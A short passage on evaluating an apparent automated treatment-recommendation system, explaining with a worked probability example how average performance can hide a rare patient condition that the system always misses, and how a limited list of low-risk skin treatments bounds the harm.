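Averages also hide rare groups here. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes a treatment on the list unsafe, and the system always misses it. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients has the condition. The short list of treatments limits the harm, because a bad reaction to a skin cream is seldom dangerous and the patient can stop using it.
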